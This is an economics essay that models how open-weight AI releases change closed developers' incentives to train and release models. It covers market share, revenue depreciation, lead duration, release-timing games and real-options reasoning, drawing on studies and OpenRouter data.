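*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a market where businesses vary continuously in how much they gain from AI. Each chooses between a free open model and a closed one with a fee, and at a given fee, demand for the closed model rises with its quality lead. If the seller sets the fee that maximises its revenue, the paper's equations imply that a larger lead raises the fee in proportion and leaves the number of buyers unchanged. Revenue is then proportional to the lead, so the extra revenue from replacing an old closed model with a new one doesn't depend on the free model's quality. This matches jessicata's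 result but doesn't require customers to be identical.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reach a less neutral answer by holding prices fixed and letting customers switch models. Fixed prices have some basis, since developers changed the listed price of a closed model on OpenRouter in only 4.8% of the months it was on sale. They assume logit demand, in which buyers weigh capability and price but also have individual preferences that the researchers treat as random. They estimate *θ*, which measures how strongly capability affects the choice, at 2.74, so a lead of one standard deviation in capability, roughly a year's progress at the frontier, multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen.

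If *s* is a model's share, the return on a small improvement is proportional to

*s*(1 + *θ* − *θs*).

Part of the return on an upgrade comes from existing customers, who get more from a better model and use it more. The rest comes from customers who switch from other models. A small improvement wins few of these customers if the model has a tiny share of the market, or if nearly everyone already uses it and few are left to win.

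A better rival, free or paid, lowers *s*. Whether this reduces the return depends on where *s* started:

| Share before the rival improves | Share afterwards | Return before | Return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The return to improving a model peaks when its share is (1 + *θ*)/(2*θ*), or 0.68 when *θ* is 2.74. A rival's improvement lowers the return if and only if the model's share is below that point. The highest share of any model in the data was 0.47, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February 2025, so every model was in the range where better rivals discourage improvement. Claude had 83% of paid revenue at the time, but the formula uses its share of all tokens, including those from free services.

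This conclusion does not depend on the exact estimate of *θ*. The threshold equals one half plus 1/(2*θ*), so it is above one half however sensitive customers are to capability. The conclusion could fail in settings the data don't cover, such as a developer's own consumer app or a speciality where one model handles nearly all the work.

Zhang and colleagues find that only the developer of a dominant model gains a stronger incentive to upgrade, whereas Aghion and colleagues found that competition spurs evenly matched firms to innovate. The results differ because, in Aghion and colleagues' model, these firms want to escape competition that has squeezed their profit margins, while Zhang and colleagues hold prices fixed, which rules out this motive.

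### The effect of a narrower gap

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how a better open-weight option would affect closed developers. Between February 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations, or by 0.36 before rounding. In their model, an improvement of that size raises the outside option's share from 19% to 39%. If every closed developer then stopped improving its models, each would lose about 66% of its share to the open option within a year, compared with 41% without the improvement.

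This calculation is hypothetical. In the theory, the outside option is an open-weight model sold at cost, but in the data it consists of free services, small models and models without benchmark scores, while the main paid open-weight models count as competitors. The measured outside share fell from 0.27 in the period up to May 2025 to 0.15 afterwards, even though open models had become much better relative to the frontier. The 0.19 is not the share of use going to open-weight models.

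The same formula for market shares can show what the change would do to an upgrade. Zhang and colleagues assume three closed developers with equal shares of 0.27. If one of them upgrades while prices and the other two developers' models stay the same, its share of use changes as follows:

| | Outside option at 0.19 | Outside option at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the present model | 27.0% | 20.3% |
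| Share after a 0.3-standard-deviation upgrade | 45.7% | 36.7% |
| Gain from that upgrade | 18.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Share after a 1-standard-deviation upgrade | 85.1% | 79.8% |
| Gain from that upgrade | 58.1 points | 59.5 points |

The better open option reduces the gain from the smaller upgrade by about an eighth and slightly increases the gain from the larger one. If customers also use a more capable model more heavily, as the threshold formula assumes, the returns fall by about 16% for the smaller upgrade and 4% for the larger. In both versions, the loss in revenue is much larger than any reduction in the incentive to make the larger upgrade. A developer that keeps its present model loses a quarter of its share.

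### Private and social returns

Less training of closed models would be no loss to society if developers were already doing too much of it. They might be, because some of a developer's gain from an upgrade is profit taken from rivals. But customers usually gain more from a better model than they pay for it, and the developer ignores this surplus. If the surplus is larger than the profit taken from rivals, developers train too little.

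Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken is 74% of the unpaid-for gain, so developers invest too little. If *s*₀ is the outside option's share and *s* is the developer's, the ratio is

(1 − *s*₀ − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

With shares of 0.19 and 0.27, the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or about 0.74. It is below one because some of an upgrade's new customers come from the outside option, so no closed developer loses profit on them. On these figures, a planner who counted everyone's gains would value a small improvement 17% more than the developer does. When the outside option's share rises to 0.39, the ratio falls to 0.51. Customers benefit from the better open option, but the developer's incentive to improve its closed model falls further below the social value of the improvement.

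For a related reason, Arrow expected too little spending on invention. Someone who discovers that a metal resists heat can't easily charge other inventors who use that discovery to test similar metals. He also described a conflict that open weights create. Existing information does the most good when it is free to everyone, but giving it away provides no reward for producing it.

One of the two assumptions behind the 74% is logit demand, which means that a new model draws customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's share. If new closed models instead drew most of their customers from other closed models, more of their revenue would be profit taken from rivals, and developers could be investing too much. Zhang and colleagues checked this within individual applications and found that switching was close to proportional, though the estimate was imprecise.

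The other assumption is static pricing, in which each developer sets the launch price that maximises its profit given its rivals' prices. The main estimate of customers' sensitivity to price conflicts with this assumption, because it is so low that a developer could earn more by raising its price. Other methods gave estimates up to three times as high. Across all the estimates, and with profit margins of 40% to 80%, the ratio stayed below one, ranging from 0.15 to 0.89. However, the margins came from developers of open-weight models, since closed developers don't disclose theirs. The calculation counts only profits, customers' gains and computing costs, so it cannot show whether faster training is desirable once accidents and misuse are included.

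### Motives other than profit

Open weights can also lower rivals' training costs and lead governments to spend more, whatever happens to profits. Other objections to jessicata's conclusion concern the developer's own motives.

A developer may want the best model for its reputation or to attract researchers. If it values that status at $100 million and would lose it when a free model overtook its own, an upgrade that keeps it ahead, listed in the table at $200 million, is worth $300 million, enough to justify the $250 million training run. The value of status can outweigh the lost revenue, but only for a developer that an open model is about to overtake. While open-weight models trail the frontier, the leading laboratories are more likely to lose their status to each other. Prestige probably matters more among publishers of open models, where one strong release can push the previous leader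 to release its next model sooner.

Founders' optimism is another reason to expect training to continue after returns fall. *The Effect of Overconfidence and Underconfidence on Entrepreneurial Intent* (Bakels, 2023) cites research from 1988 in which 81% of new business owners put their chance of success at 70%. Suppose an upgrade costs $150 million and brings in $300 million if it succeeds. A founder who believes the chance of success is 70% expects $210 million and trains, even if the true chance is 40% and the true expected revenue is only $120 million. If a better free model cuts the revenue from success to $200 million, the same founder expects $140 million and stops. Optimism keeps training going for longer, but the free model still reduces the incentive to train. However, a 1980s survey of new business owners is weak evidence about companies that need lenders and shareholders to agree.

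A developer that dislikes pushing the frontier is a harder case for jessicata's conclusion. It might hold back a stronger model while its current one sells well, then release it once an open model catches up. A dislike proportional to the developer's lead over the open model doesn't produce this behaviour, because revenue is proportional to the same lead and the dislike only scales down the reward.

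An open release can speed up progress without making training more profitable if a developer limits how far it will go beyond the best available model. Suppose a laboratory refuses to exceed that model by more than $1 of daily value. If its own $10 model is the best available, it will train nothing worth more than $11. If a free model worth $12 appears, the limit rises to $13. Upgrading to the limit adds $100 million in either case, so the financial return is the same, but the open release leads the laboratory to build a more capable model.

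## How long a lead lasts and whether it repays the training run

In the earlier worked examples, a developer had 100 days to sell a new model. In a real market, the selling period ends when customers can get a comparable model elsewhere, and the training run pays off only if the developer has earned back its cost by then.

### A lead as a selling period

Take the upgrade from $10 to $13 of daily value again. It brings in an extra $3 million a day from a million customers and costs $250 million to train, so the developer needs 84 days of sales to recover the cost. Suppose an equally good free model will appear on a known date, after which the upgrade earns nothing more. The table counts days from the planned launch and compares a punctual launch with one that comes 30 days late:

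| Free model appears | Profit if on time | Profit if 30 days late | Part of revenue lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 180 | $290 million | $200 million | 17% |
| Day 120 | $110 million | $20 million | 25% |
| Day 90 | $20 million | −$70 million | 33% |

The delay costs $90 million in every row. A developer with a six-month lead can absorb that, but it turns a small profit into a loss for a developer with a three-month lead. Raschka measured a lead of about three months in December 2026.

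These figures assume that the free model's release date doesn't depend on the closed developer. If open developers learn from the closed model's outputs, launching the closed model late also delays the free one, so the late launch costs less than $90 million.

In practice, leads also end gradually, because customers take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about a third of eventual switching happens within three weeks after the available alternatives change, and two thirds within about two months. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, likewise found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. A developer's revenue therefore takes time to build after launch, and some of it continues after a comparable model appears.

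### How fast a model loses its market

Economic depreciation is the rate at which an unchanged model loses earning power. A model's weights don't wear out as a machine does, so any loss of value comes from better alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues measured this loss with weekly OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each released version as a separate product, multiplied its tokens by its listed price, and calculated its share of all paid revenue on the site. They called a version "frontier" if its capability was in the top tenth of those on sale when it arrived. For 62 such versions they started the clock four weeks after launch, once the first rush of adoption was over:

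| Time since the fourth week | Revenue share left, median frontier version |
|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 100% |
| 12 weeks | 50% |
| 20 weeks | 25% |
| 1 year | 4% |

The paper states rates in log points, and each log point of decline divides a quantity by about 2.72. The paper's central estimate for a frontier version is a decline of 3.2 log points a year, which leaves 4% of the starting level after one year. Other ways of measuring give declines of 2.4 to 3.6 log points a year, which leave 9% to 3%.

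OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the usual pattern, rising to 18% of paid revenue and then falling in steps to under 1% by one year after launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined faster. It had more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its next model.

Developers keep serving a model long after most of its customers have left. They typically announce its retirement eleven months after release and switch it off at sixteen months. By the announcement, the median version has fallen to 2.5% of its peak share and has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

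### Who takes the customers

Every model's share changes at once, so it is hard to tell which rival took which customers. Zhang and colleagues used old models as a baseline. If a version is at least 26 weeks old and its price hasn't changed, it is presumably as attractive this week as last week. When such versions lose share as a group, the alternatives must have improved, so the researchers could assign the loss to whichever models gained.

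Of the share lost by the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after launch, 84% went to newer versions from other developers and 14% went to newer versions from the same developer. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

The 84% estimate is uncertain. Resampling the 28 versions gives a range of 63% to 112%, where a figure above 100% means that the old versions had gained some appeal of their own. A broader definition of the frontier lowers the estimate to about two thirds. Customers may also prefer to stay with the same developer when they upgrade. Allowing for that raises the part taken by the developer's own newer versions to about a third, while rivals still take 79%.

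Prices matter little here because sellers rarely change the price of a model already on the market. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year through the release of new models that offered more for the money. Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new versions and contract discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenRouter's list prices would show the lower launch prices but not the contract discounts.

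None of these figures isolates the effect of open-weight models. "Newer versions from other developers" includes both closed models and paid open-weight ones, so a customer who leaves GPT for Claude counts the same as one who leaves for DeepSeek. The outside option took 6% to 9% of the lost share, but it excludes the main paid open-weight models, so that figure isn't the share lost to open-weight models either.

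The paper's demand model gives a rough idea of how much open models could contribute. With prices unchanged, a version loses share at the rate

*θ* × (the sum over all alternatives of share × rate of improvement),

where *θ*, the sensitivity of customers to capability, is 2.74. An alternative does more damage if it has more customers or improves faster. Suppose open-weight models had half of all use and improved as fast as the frontier, at 1.03 standard deviations a year. They would account for 1.4 log points of a closed version's yearly loss, about half the total.

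This rate rises only if open models improve faster than the frontier. An open model that always trails by four months reduces the share that a closed version wins at launch, but afterwards it erodes that share no faster than a closed rival with the same customers would. Between early 2024 and May 2026, open models gained on the frontier by about 0.16 standard deviations a year, which adds 0.2 log points in this example. A closed developer loses much less from this narrowing of the gap than from open models following at a constant lag.

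### Programming and translation

A lead lasts much longer in some kinds of work than in others. Zhang and colleagues repeated their measurements within twelve uses, this time with shares of tokens instead of revenue:

| Use | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Sensitivity to capability (*θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Legal | 22 weeks | 1.5 |
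| Role-play | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Health | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
| Translation | No measured decay | 1.8 |

Programmers are the most sensitive to capability. By these estimates, a capability lead of half a standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about 4.5 in programming, compared with 2.5 in translation. The next model to take the lead gets the same advantage, so a better coding model soon loses the customers it wins. Programming makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use, so the twelve-week half-life for the whole site mostly describes coding models.

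On average, the formula predicts the speed of decline well. Across the twelve uses, the measured rates average 0.96 times the predicted ones, and the ratio is about the same for models released after the period used to estimate *θ*. Translation is the clear exception, with a predicted loss of about 3% a week and no measured loss.

Translation customers adopt new models slowly. The average frontier version had 1.6% of translation tokens one to two months after launch and 3.0% near the end of its first year. In programming, its share fell from 4.3% to 0.5% over the same period. Measured from each version's peak instead of its fourth week, translation share did fall, but at about a third of the predicted rate.

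### Buyers outside OpenRouter

These estimates come from OpenRouter's customers, who can change models by editing one line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy there.

Companies seem to switch providers more slowly. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in the past year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. An old model may still lose its value quickly among these teams, but its provider keeps their business when they move to its next version. The finding that rivals take four fifths of the lost share probably doesn't apply to them.

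Some customers don't upgrade at all. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of hosted open-weight models in use at the same time. A version that has passed a company's tests and cost checks can remain the safe choice after a stronger one appears. The data are a snapshot, so they can't show how long customers waited before upgrading.

A developer can change the default model in its own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, on the day of a release, so the old version's traffic there probably falls at least as fast as it does on OpenRouter. The company doesn't lose revenue from this switch, because the same subscribers are still paying.

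### Lost share and lost revenue

A model can lose nearly all its market share and still earn about as much as before if the market grows fast enough. A model with 10% of a market worth $100 million a year earns $10 million. If a year later it has 0.8% of a market worth $1.2 billion, it earns $9.6 million.

That is roughly what happened on OpenRouter, where paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median one was earning only 8% less than it had four weeks after launch. Developers' total revenue grew more slowly than OpenRouter's, by about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic, according to Zhang and colleagues. If OpenRouter had grown at those rates, a version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

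Depreciation also reduces what a developer can expect if it stops releasing models. In the paper's demand model, a closed developer with 27% of the market that stopped while its rivals continued would lose share at 2.07 log points a year, leaving it with an eighth of its former share after twelve months. Rapid depreciation is therefore not in itself a reason to skip the next model.

### What a version has to earn

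Whether a version repays its cost depends on its revenue soon after launch, the share it keeps and the growth of the market. Let *R* be its annualised revenue four weeks after launch, meaning that week's revenue multiplied up to a full year. Let *M* be its lifetime revenue, discounted at 10% a year, as a multiple of *R*. The version repays a development cost *C* if

profit margin × *M* × *R* ≥ *C*.

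Zhang and colleagues calculated *M* from the median path of decline. With a margin of 60%, a version that cost $1 billion needs the following revenue:

| Growth of the market in a year | *M*, in years | *R* as a multiple of cost | *R* needed for a $1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 4.2 | $4.2 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | 3.1 | $3.1 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | 2.6 | $2.6 billion |
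| About 12-fold | 1.20 | 1.4 | $1.4 billion |

In the second row, the version earns $3.1 billion × 0.53, or about $1.65 billion, over its life, and 60% of that is about $1 billion. The researchers consider the second and third rows the most realistic, so their rule is that a version needs annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its cost within a month of launch.

Anthropic's recent growth would support a lower requirement. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, up 1,127% in a year, or about twelvefold, as in the last row. Most of it came from customers paying for tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But Anthropic won some of that business with newer and better models, and an old version wouldn't have earned that part. Anthropic's quarterly growth also fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Nolan reports.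 Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, close to the third row.

The 60% margin looks high by 2025 standards. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue after paying for the computing that served its users, including free ones. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic is 40%. At a 40% margin, the required revenue rises to 3.8–4.7 times the cost, and at 30% it rises to 5.1–6.3 times.

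The rule also counts all of a new version's revenue, including sales the developer's current model would have made anyway. If those sales make up a fifth of the new version's revenue, the required revenue at a 60% margin rises from $2.6–3.1 billion to $3.2–3.9 billion.

Even so, a leading developer in late 2026 can meet this test for a $1 billion run. The $3.1 billion it needs is less than 5% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. In mid-2025, the same run would have needed almost a third of the $10 billion annualised revenue of OpenAI, then the largest developer.

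For ten closed model versions with rough estimates of the final training run's cost, Zhang and colleagues found that lifetime revenue at a 60% margin repaid that cost 2.6 times over in the median case. But the final run is only a small part of the total cost. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year. If a model with a $1 billion final run has to pay for $10 billion of research, it needs annualised revenue of $26–31 billion.

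Sevilla and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship for about four months from August 2025. All of OpenAI's products brought in about $6 billion in that time, and serving users cost about $4 billion, which left $2 billion. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 therefore didn't repay even a narrow estimate of its development cost while it was the flagship. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also a closed model, arguably overtook it within three months.

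Anthropic was in a similar position that year. By Epoch AI's figures, it had $1.8 billion of its $4.5 billion in revenue left after serving costs, and it spent $4.1 billion on training. Its finances have since improved a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, its total operating expenses of $17.5 billion only slightly exceeded its revenue, and they included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion that quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

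### What the next version inherits

A developer can rationally train a version that doesn't repay its full cost, because part of the spending also benefits later versions. The data, methods, software and partly trained models behind GPT-5 remain useful for GPT-6. Zhang and colleagues call this the capability that a developer carries forward, which loses value much more slowly than any single version.

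To estimate how slowly a lead shrinks, they identified 47 months in which a developer's own release moved that developer sharply ahead of the average of the five leading developers. The lead was 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the jump, 0.33 six months later and 0.20 after a year. It shrank by about 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, depending on how they defined a jump, while the revenue share of a model version shrank by 3.2.

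Suppose a developer spends $1 billion, half on work that serves only the next version and half on know-how it can reuse. After a year, the version-specific work is worth about $20 million relative to the market, while the know-how is still worth $250–300 million. If the developer had spent all the money on version-specific work, about $40 million would remain.

Whether training pays therefore depends heavily on the split between the two, which no developer discloses. The slower rate is also imprecise. With the lowest threshold for a jump, the estimate is 0.74 log points (90% interval 0.17 to 1.42). Even the top of that interval is less than half the rate for a version.

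A closed developer can lose a version's customers to an open-weight model that matches it, but the developer keeps the know-how it used to build that version. If it expects to stay ahead through its next few releases, it can accept a short selling period for each one. A developer that plans only one model, or is unsure whether it can finance the next, has to recover the whole cost from one version.

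### When two developers time their releases

If each lead is short, developers also have to decide how often to release a better model. Every release has fixed costs, such as safety testing and server setup, so small improvements aren't worth releasing one at a time. A developer saves them up until the expected gain is large enough, and it waits longer when the fixed costs are higher.

Zhang and colleagues built a game to show how a rival changes this timing. In it, two identical closed developers sell models while the research frontier advances steadily. Each month, a developer can either pay a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or keep selling its current one. The estimated demand model determines their market shares, and an open-weight option trails the frontier by a constant distance.

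The developers do best by taking turns in the lead. In the earlier example of three equal developers, moving 0.3 standard deviations ahead raised a developer's share from 27% to 46%. Falling 0.3 behind would cut it to 14%. A developer that spends half its time ahead and half behind therefore averages 30%, more than the 27% it would get by staying level. This is a game of preemption, in which a developer that waits too long lets its rival jump ahead first.

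The cost of a release, as a percentage of the market's annual revenue, determines how often the lead changes:

| Cost of a release | Releases per developer per year | Changes of lead per year | Usual wait after a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 12 | 1 month |
| 0.6% to 0.8% | 4 | 8 | 2 months |
| 1% to 3% | No pure equilibrium | | |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 | 6 months |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 5 months |

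At costs of 1% to 3%, the researchers found no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed release rules that both developers would keep. Whenever one developer switched to its best reply, the other wanted to change its own rule, and the replies cycled. There might still be an equilibrium in which the developers release at random times, but the researchers considered only fixed rules.

Free models can affect this timing by shrinking the revenue that closed developers compete for. In a market worth $100 billion a year, a $600 million release costs 0.6% of annual revenue, and each developer releases four times a year. If free models cut the market to $50 billion, the same release costs 1.2%, and developers no longer alternate steadily. If free models cut it to $15 billion, the release costs 4%, and each developer releases only three times in two years.

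The researchers also calculated how often a cartel would release models if it ran both developers to maximise their joint profit. At every cost, it released less often than two rivals would, because some of the revenue that one rival gains from a new release comes from the other. At a cost of 0.6%, for example, each developer made three releases a year under the cartel instead of four.

The real market only partly resembles the game. Anthropic's frontier releases typically came one week after a rival's, faster than the game predicts. Its position was also steadier than in the game, with the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although individual models rose and fell quickly. The game also makes the developers' task easier than it really is, because its open-weight option improves smoothly and predictably, so neither developer has to guess when the next strong free model will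 appear.

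## Deciding to train when the next open release is uncertain

A developer usually has to pay for training before it knows when the next strong open-weight model will arrive or how good it will be. Moonshot gave only twelve days' notice before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a training run can take months. To isolate the effect of this uncertainty, we can consider a single closed developer and assume that the timing and quality of open releases are random and don't depend on what it does.

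### An uncertain date

Suppose a finished closed model earns money at a steady rate until a free model matches it, and nothing afterwards. If the match will come in exactly six months, the developer gets half a year of revenue. At a discount rate of 10% a year, which allows for later money being worth less, that is worth

(1 − *e*^(−0.1 × 0.5)) / 0.1 = 0.488 years of revenue.

Now suppose the match could come on any day but takes six months on average. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of a release in the coming week is the same however long the developer has already waited. An average of six months corresponds to a hazard of 2 a year, and the selling period is then worth

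1 / (2 + 0.1) = 0.476 years of revenue.

Not knowing when the next open model will be released lowers the developer's expected revenue by about 2%. The extra months of revenue from a late release nearly make up for the months lost to an early one, but they are worth slightly less because they come later.

The risk of losing money rises much more. The $250 million upgrade from the earlier examples pays for itself after 84 days of sales, so it is safe if the match is certain to take six months. With the random date, there is a 37% chance that the match comes within those 84 days.

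Because training takes time, uncertainty about when the next open model will arrive can strengthen the incentive to train. Suppose a run takes six months and sales start only when it ends. If a free model of equal quality is certain to arrive at six months, the developer has no time to sell its own model first. If the free model is equally likely to arrive at three or nine months, the average is still six months, but the developer has a 50% chance of three months of sales, or 1.5 months on average. If the arrival date instead follows a constant hazard rate with the same six-month average, the developer can expect 2.2 months of sales.

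This happens because the selling period can't be shorter than zero. If an open release matches the model three months after completion, the developer earns three months of revenue first, but a match three months before completion leaves it no worse off than a match on the day itself.

Uncertainty about when a free model will arrive hurts the developer, however, if something else will end the selling period anyway. Suppose a closed rival will certainly overtake a finished model after six months. If a free model is equally likely to arrive after three months or nine, the developer can expect 4.5 months of sales, because an early arrival cuts sales to three months and a late one leaves them at six. If the free model were certain to arrive after six months, the developer could expect the full six. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models from other developers took most of the share that old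 frontier models lost, so this case is probably common.

### Uncertain quality

Suppose a closed model is worth 10 to customers over its selling period, and the developer can charge the difference between that and the value of the free model. If the free model will certainly be worth 8, the developer earns 2. If it is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, its average value is still 8, but the developer earns either 6 or nothing, for an average of 3.

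Uncertainty about the next open release raises the developer's average revenue only if the free model might turn out better than the closed one. Suppose the closed model is worth 10 to customers, and the developer can charge the difference between that and the free model's value. If the free model is equally likely to be worth 7 or 9, the developer earns 3 or 1, which averages 2, the same as if the free model were certain to be worth 8. If it is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, the developer earns 6 or 0, which averages 3. Revenue can't fall below zero because customers leave when the free model is better. The average would be 2 again if the developer had to pay customers 2 in that case.

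This gain disappears if a closed rival already limits the price. If the rival's model is worth 9, the developer can charge only 1, even when the free model is poor. The developer can still charge 1 if the free model is certain to be worth 8. If the free model could be worth either 4 or 12, the developer can charge 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 0.5.

A developer with a model already on sale faces a similar limit, because a poor free model also helps it sell its present model. Take the $250 million upgrade from $10 to $13 of daily value, with a million customers and 100 days of sales:

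| Value of the free model, per day | Expected return on the upgrade | Return minus training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain | $300 million | $50 million |
| $8 or $12, equal odds | $200 million | −$50 million |
| $13 for certain | $0 | −$250 million |
| $10 or $16, equal odds | $150 million | −$100 million |

In the first two rows, uncertainty alone stops the upgrade. The free model is worth $10 on average in both, but a value of $12 lowers the return by $200 million, while a value of $8 doesn't raise it. In the last two rows, uncertainty raises the return, because a developer that expected to earn nothing now has some chance of staying ahead. Uncertainty about quality therefore discourages training when the developer expects the free model to be about as good as its present model, and encourages it when the developer expects the free model to match its next one.

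### The option to wait

Higher expected revenue doesn't necessarily lead a developer to train sooner. Suppose the closed model worth 10 in the earlier example costs 2.5 to train. If the free model will certainly be worth 8, the developer would lose 0.5 by training, so it doesn't train. If the free model is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, expected revenue rises from 2 to 3, and training immediately yields an expected profit of 0.5.

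But the developer could also wait until the free model comes out and then decide. Suppose this uses up a fifth of the selling period:

| | Free model worth 4 | Free model worth 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then decide | 4.8 − 2.5 = 2.3 | 0 (no training) | 1.15 |

Waiting costs the developer 1.2 in revenue if the free model is weak, but saves it 2.5 in training costs if the free model is strong. Uncertainty about the free model's strength makes training profitable, but it makes waiting even more profitable. Waiting remains the better choice until it uses up about 42% of the selling period, or between five and six weeks for a developer with a three-month lead.

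Economists call the ability to invest later a *real option* because it resembles a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something without the obligation. *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out the theory. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to wait and see how the market develops. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) argues that losing this option is a cost of investing, as relevant as the direct cost.

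The usual rule, to invest whenever expected benefits exceed costs, ignores that loss. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) showed that under ordinary assumptions a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. In the example above, the developer should train immediately only if its expected revenue is at least 2.5 times the training cost.

The result needs three conditions, one of which is that the developer can't recover the 2.5 it spends on training. If it could get that money back after a strong open release, it would lose nothing by training early.

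Waiting must also give the developer useful information. Under a constant hazard, the developer learns nothing about when the next release will come from a month without one. An open model's quality becomes clear once it is released, but another may follow within months, so the developer still has only a partial idea of the competition it will face. If the information it gets by waiting is right 75% of the time, waiting yields 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.5 from training immediately. If the information is right less than 73% of the time, the developer should train immediately.

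Finally, waiting is worthwhile only if no rival can take the opportunity first. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) analyses two firms that can each make one irreversible investment. Uncertainty gives both a reason to wait, but if there is an advantage to moving first, each can be driven to invest before the other, which can destroy the value of waiting.

### How fast the prize shrinks

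Real-options theory has a standard formula for when to stop waiting. Let *V* be the expected value of the revenue and *I* the cost of the investment. The firm should invest once

*V* ≥ *I* × *β* / (*β* − 1), where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}.

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* is the typical size of unpredictable changes in *V* over a year, and *δ* is the rate at which the firm loses value by waiting. With an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives these values for how many times its cost a project must be worth before the firm should go ahead:

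| Typical yearly change in expected revenue (*σ*) | A year's wait costs 4% of the value | A year's wait costs 63% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 1.13 |
| 100% | 14.4 | 1.51 |

The middle column suits something like an oil field, since the oil will still be there next year. The right-hand column is closer to a frontier model, which can lose two thirds of its revenue in a year even in a fast-growing market, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. When an asset loses value that quickly, even very large uncertainty justifies only a short delay.

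The formula is a rough guide here because it assumes that value changes gradually, while an open release can change it overnight. A developer that waits can also revise its plans and train a better model than it first intended, so it loses less by waiting than the right-hand column implies.

### Stopping midway and reusing chips

A developer can start training, save the partly trained model at intervals, and stop if a strong open release makes the rest of the run not worth paying for. Suppose it spends 1 of its 2.5 budget before the free model appears, and the other 1.5 only if the free model turns out to be worth 4. Its expected profit is half of 6 − 1.5, minus the 1 it has already spent, or 1.25. That is more than it would expect from waiting (1.15), because it keeps the full selling period, and more than from training straight through (0.5), because it can avoid spending the last 1.5.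 Starting early beats waiting as long as the developer spends less than 1.2, or about half the budget, before it learns how good the free model is.

Starting also produces information that waiting can't. A developer can find out whether a new training method works only by trying it, and it can use what it learns on later models. According to a 2009 summary of Dixit and Pindyck's article *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, a research project that looks unprofitable by itself may open up later investments, and companies that ignore this spend too little on research. Uncertainty about open releases therefore favours small experiments more than full-scale runs.

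Chips can also reduce the loss, because they can be used for other work. Suppose the developer buys chip time in advance for 2.5, so that it can train without losing any of the selling period, and rents the time out if the free model turns out to be worth 12. Buying early is then better than waiting if the developer can recover more than 1.3, just over half of what it paid.

A strong open release might even help a computing cluster find a tenant, since companies that host the free model need chips. Older clusters are harder to rent out. In November 2026, ServerNews reported in Russian, citing Bloomberg, that Microsoft planned to leave a 2023 agreement to rent computing power from Oracle. The agreement covered Nvidia hardware that was by then out of date.

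### Why lenders dislike the gamble

Shareholders gain when a free model turns out weak, but a lender is owed the same amount however well the developer does. Suppose the developer borrows the 2.5 it needs to train immediately. It can repay only if the free model is worth 4, which happens half the time, so the lender has to ask for 5 to get 2.5 back on average. When the developer repays, it keeps the remaining 1 of its revenue, so its expected profit is 0.5.

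If the lender dislikes risk, it may want an average repayment of 3 instead of 2.5. It then has to ask for 6, which is all the revenue, so the developer has no reason to train. If the developer waits and the free model proves weak, it can borrow 2.5 against a certain revenue of 4.8. Cautious lenders therefore strengthen the case for waiting. Spreading loans across several closed developers doesn't reduce the risk much, because one strong open release can hurt all of them at once.

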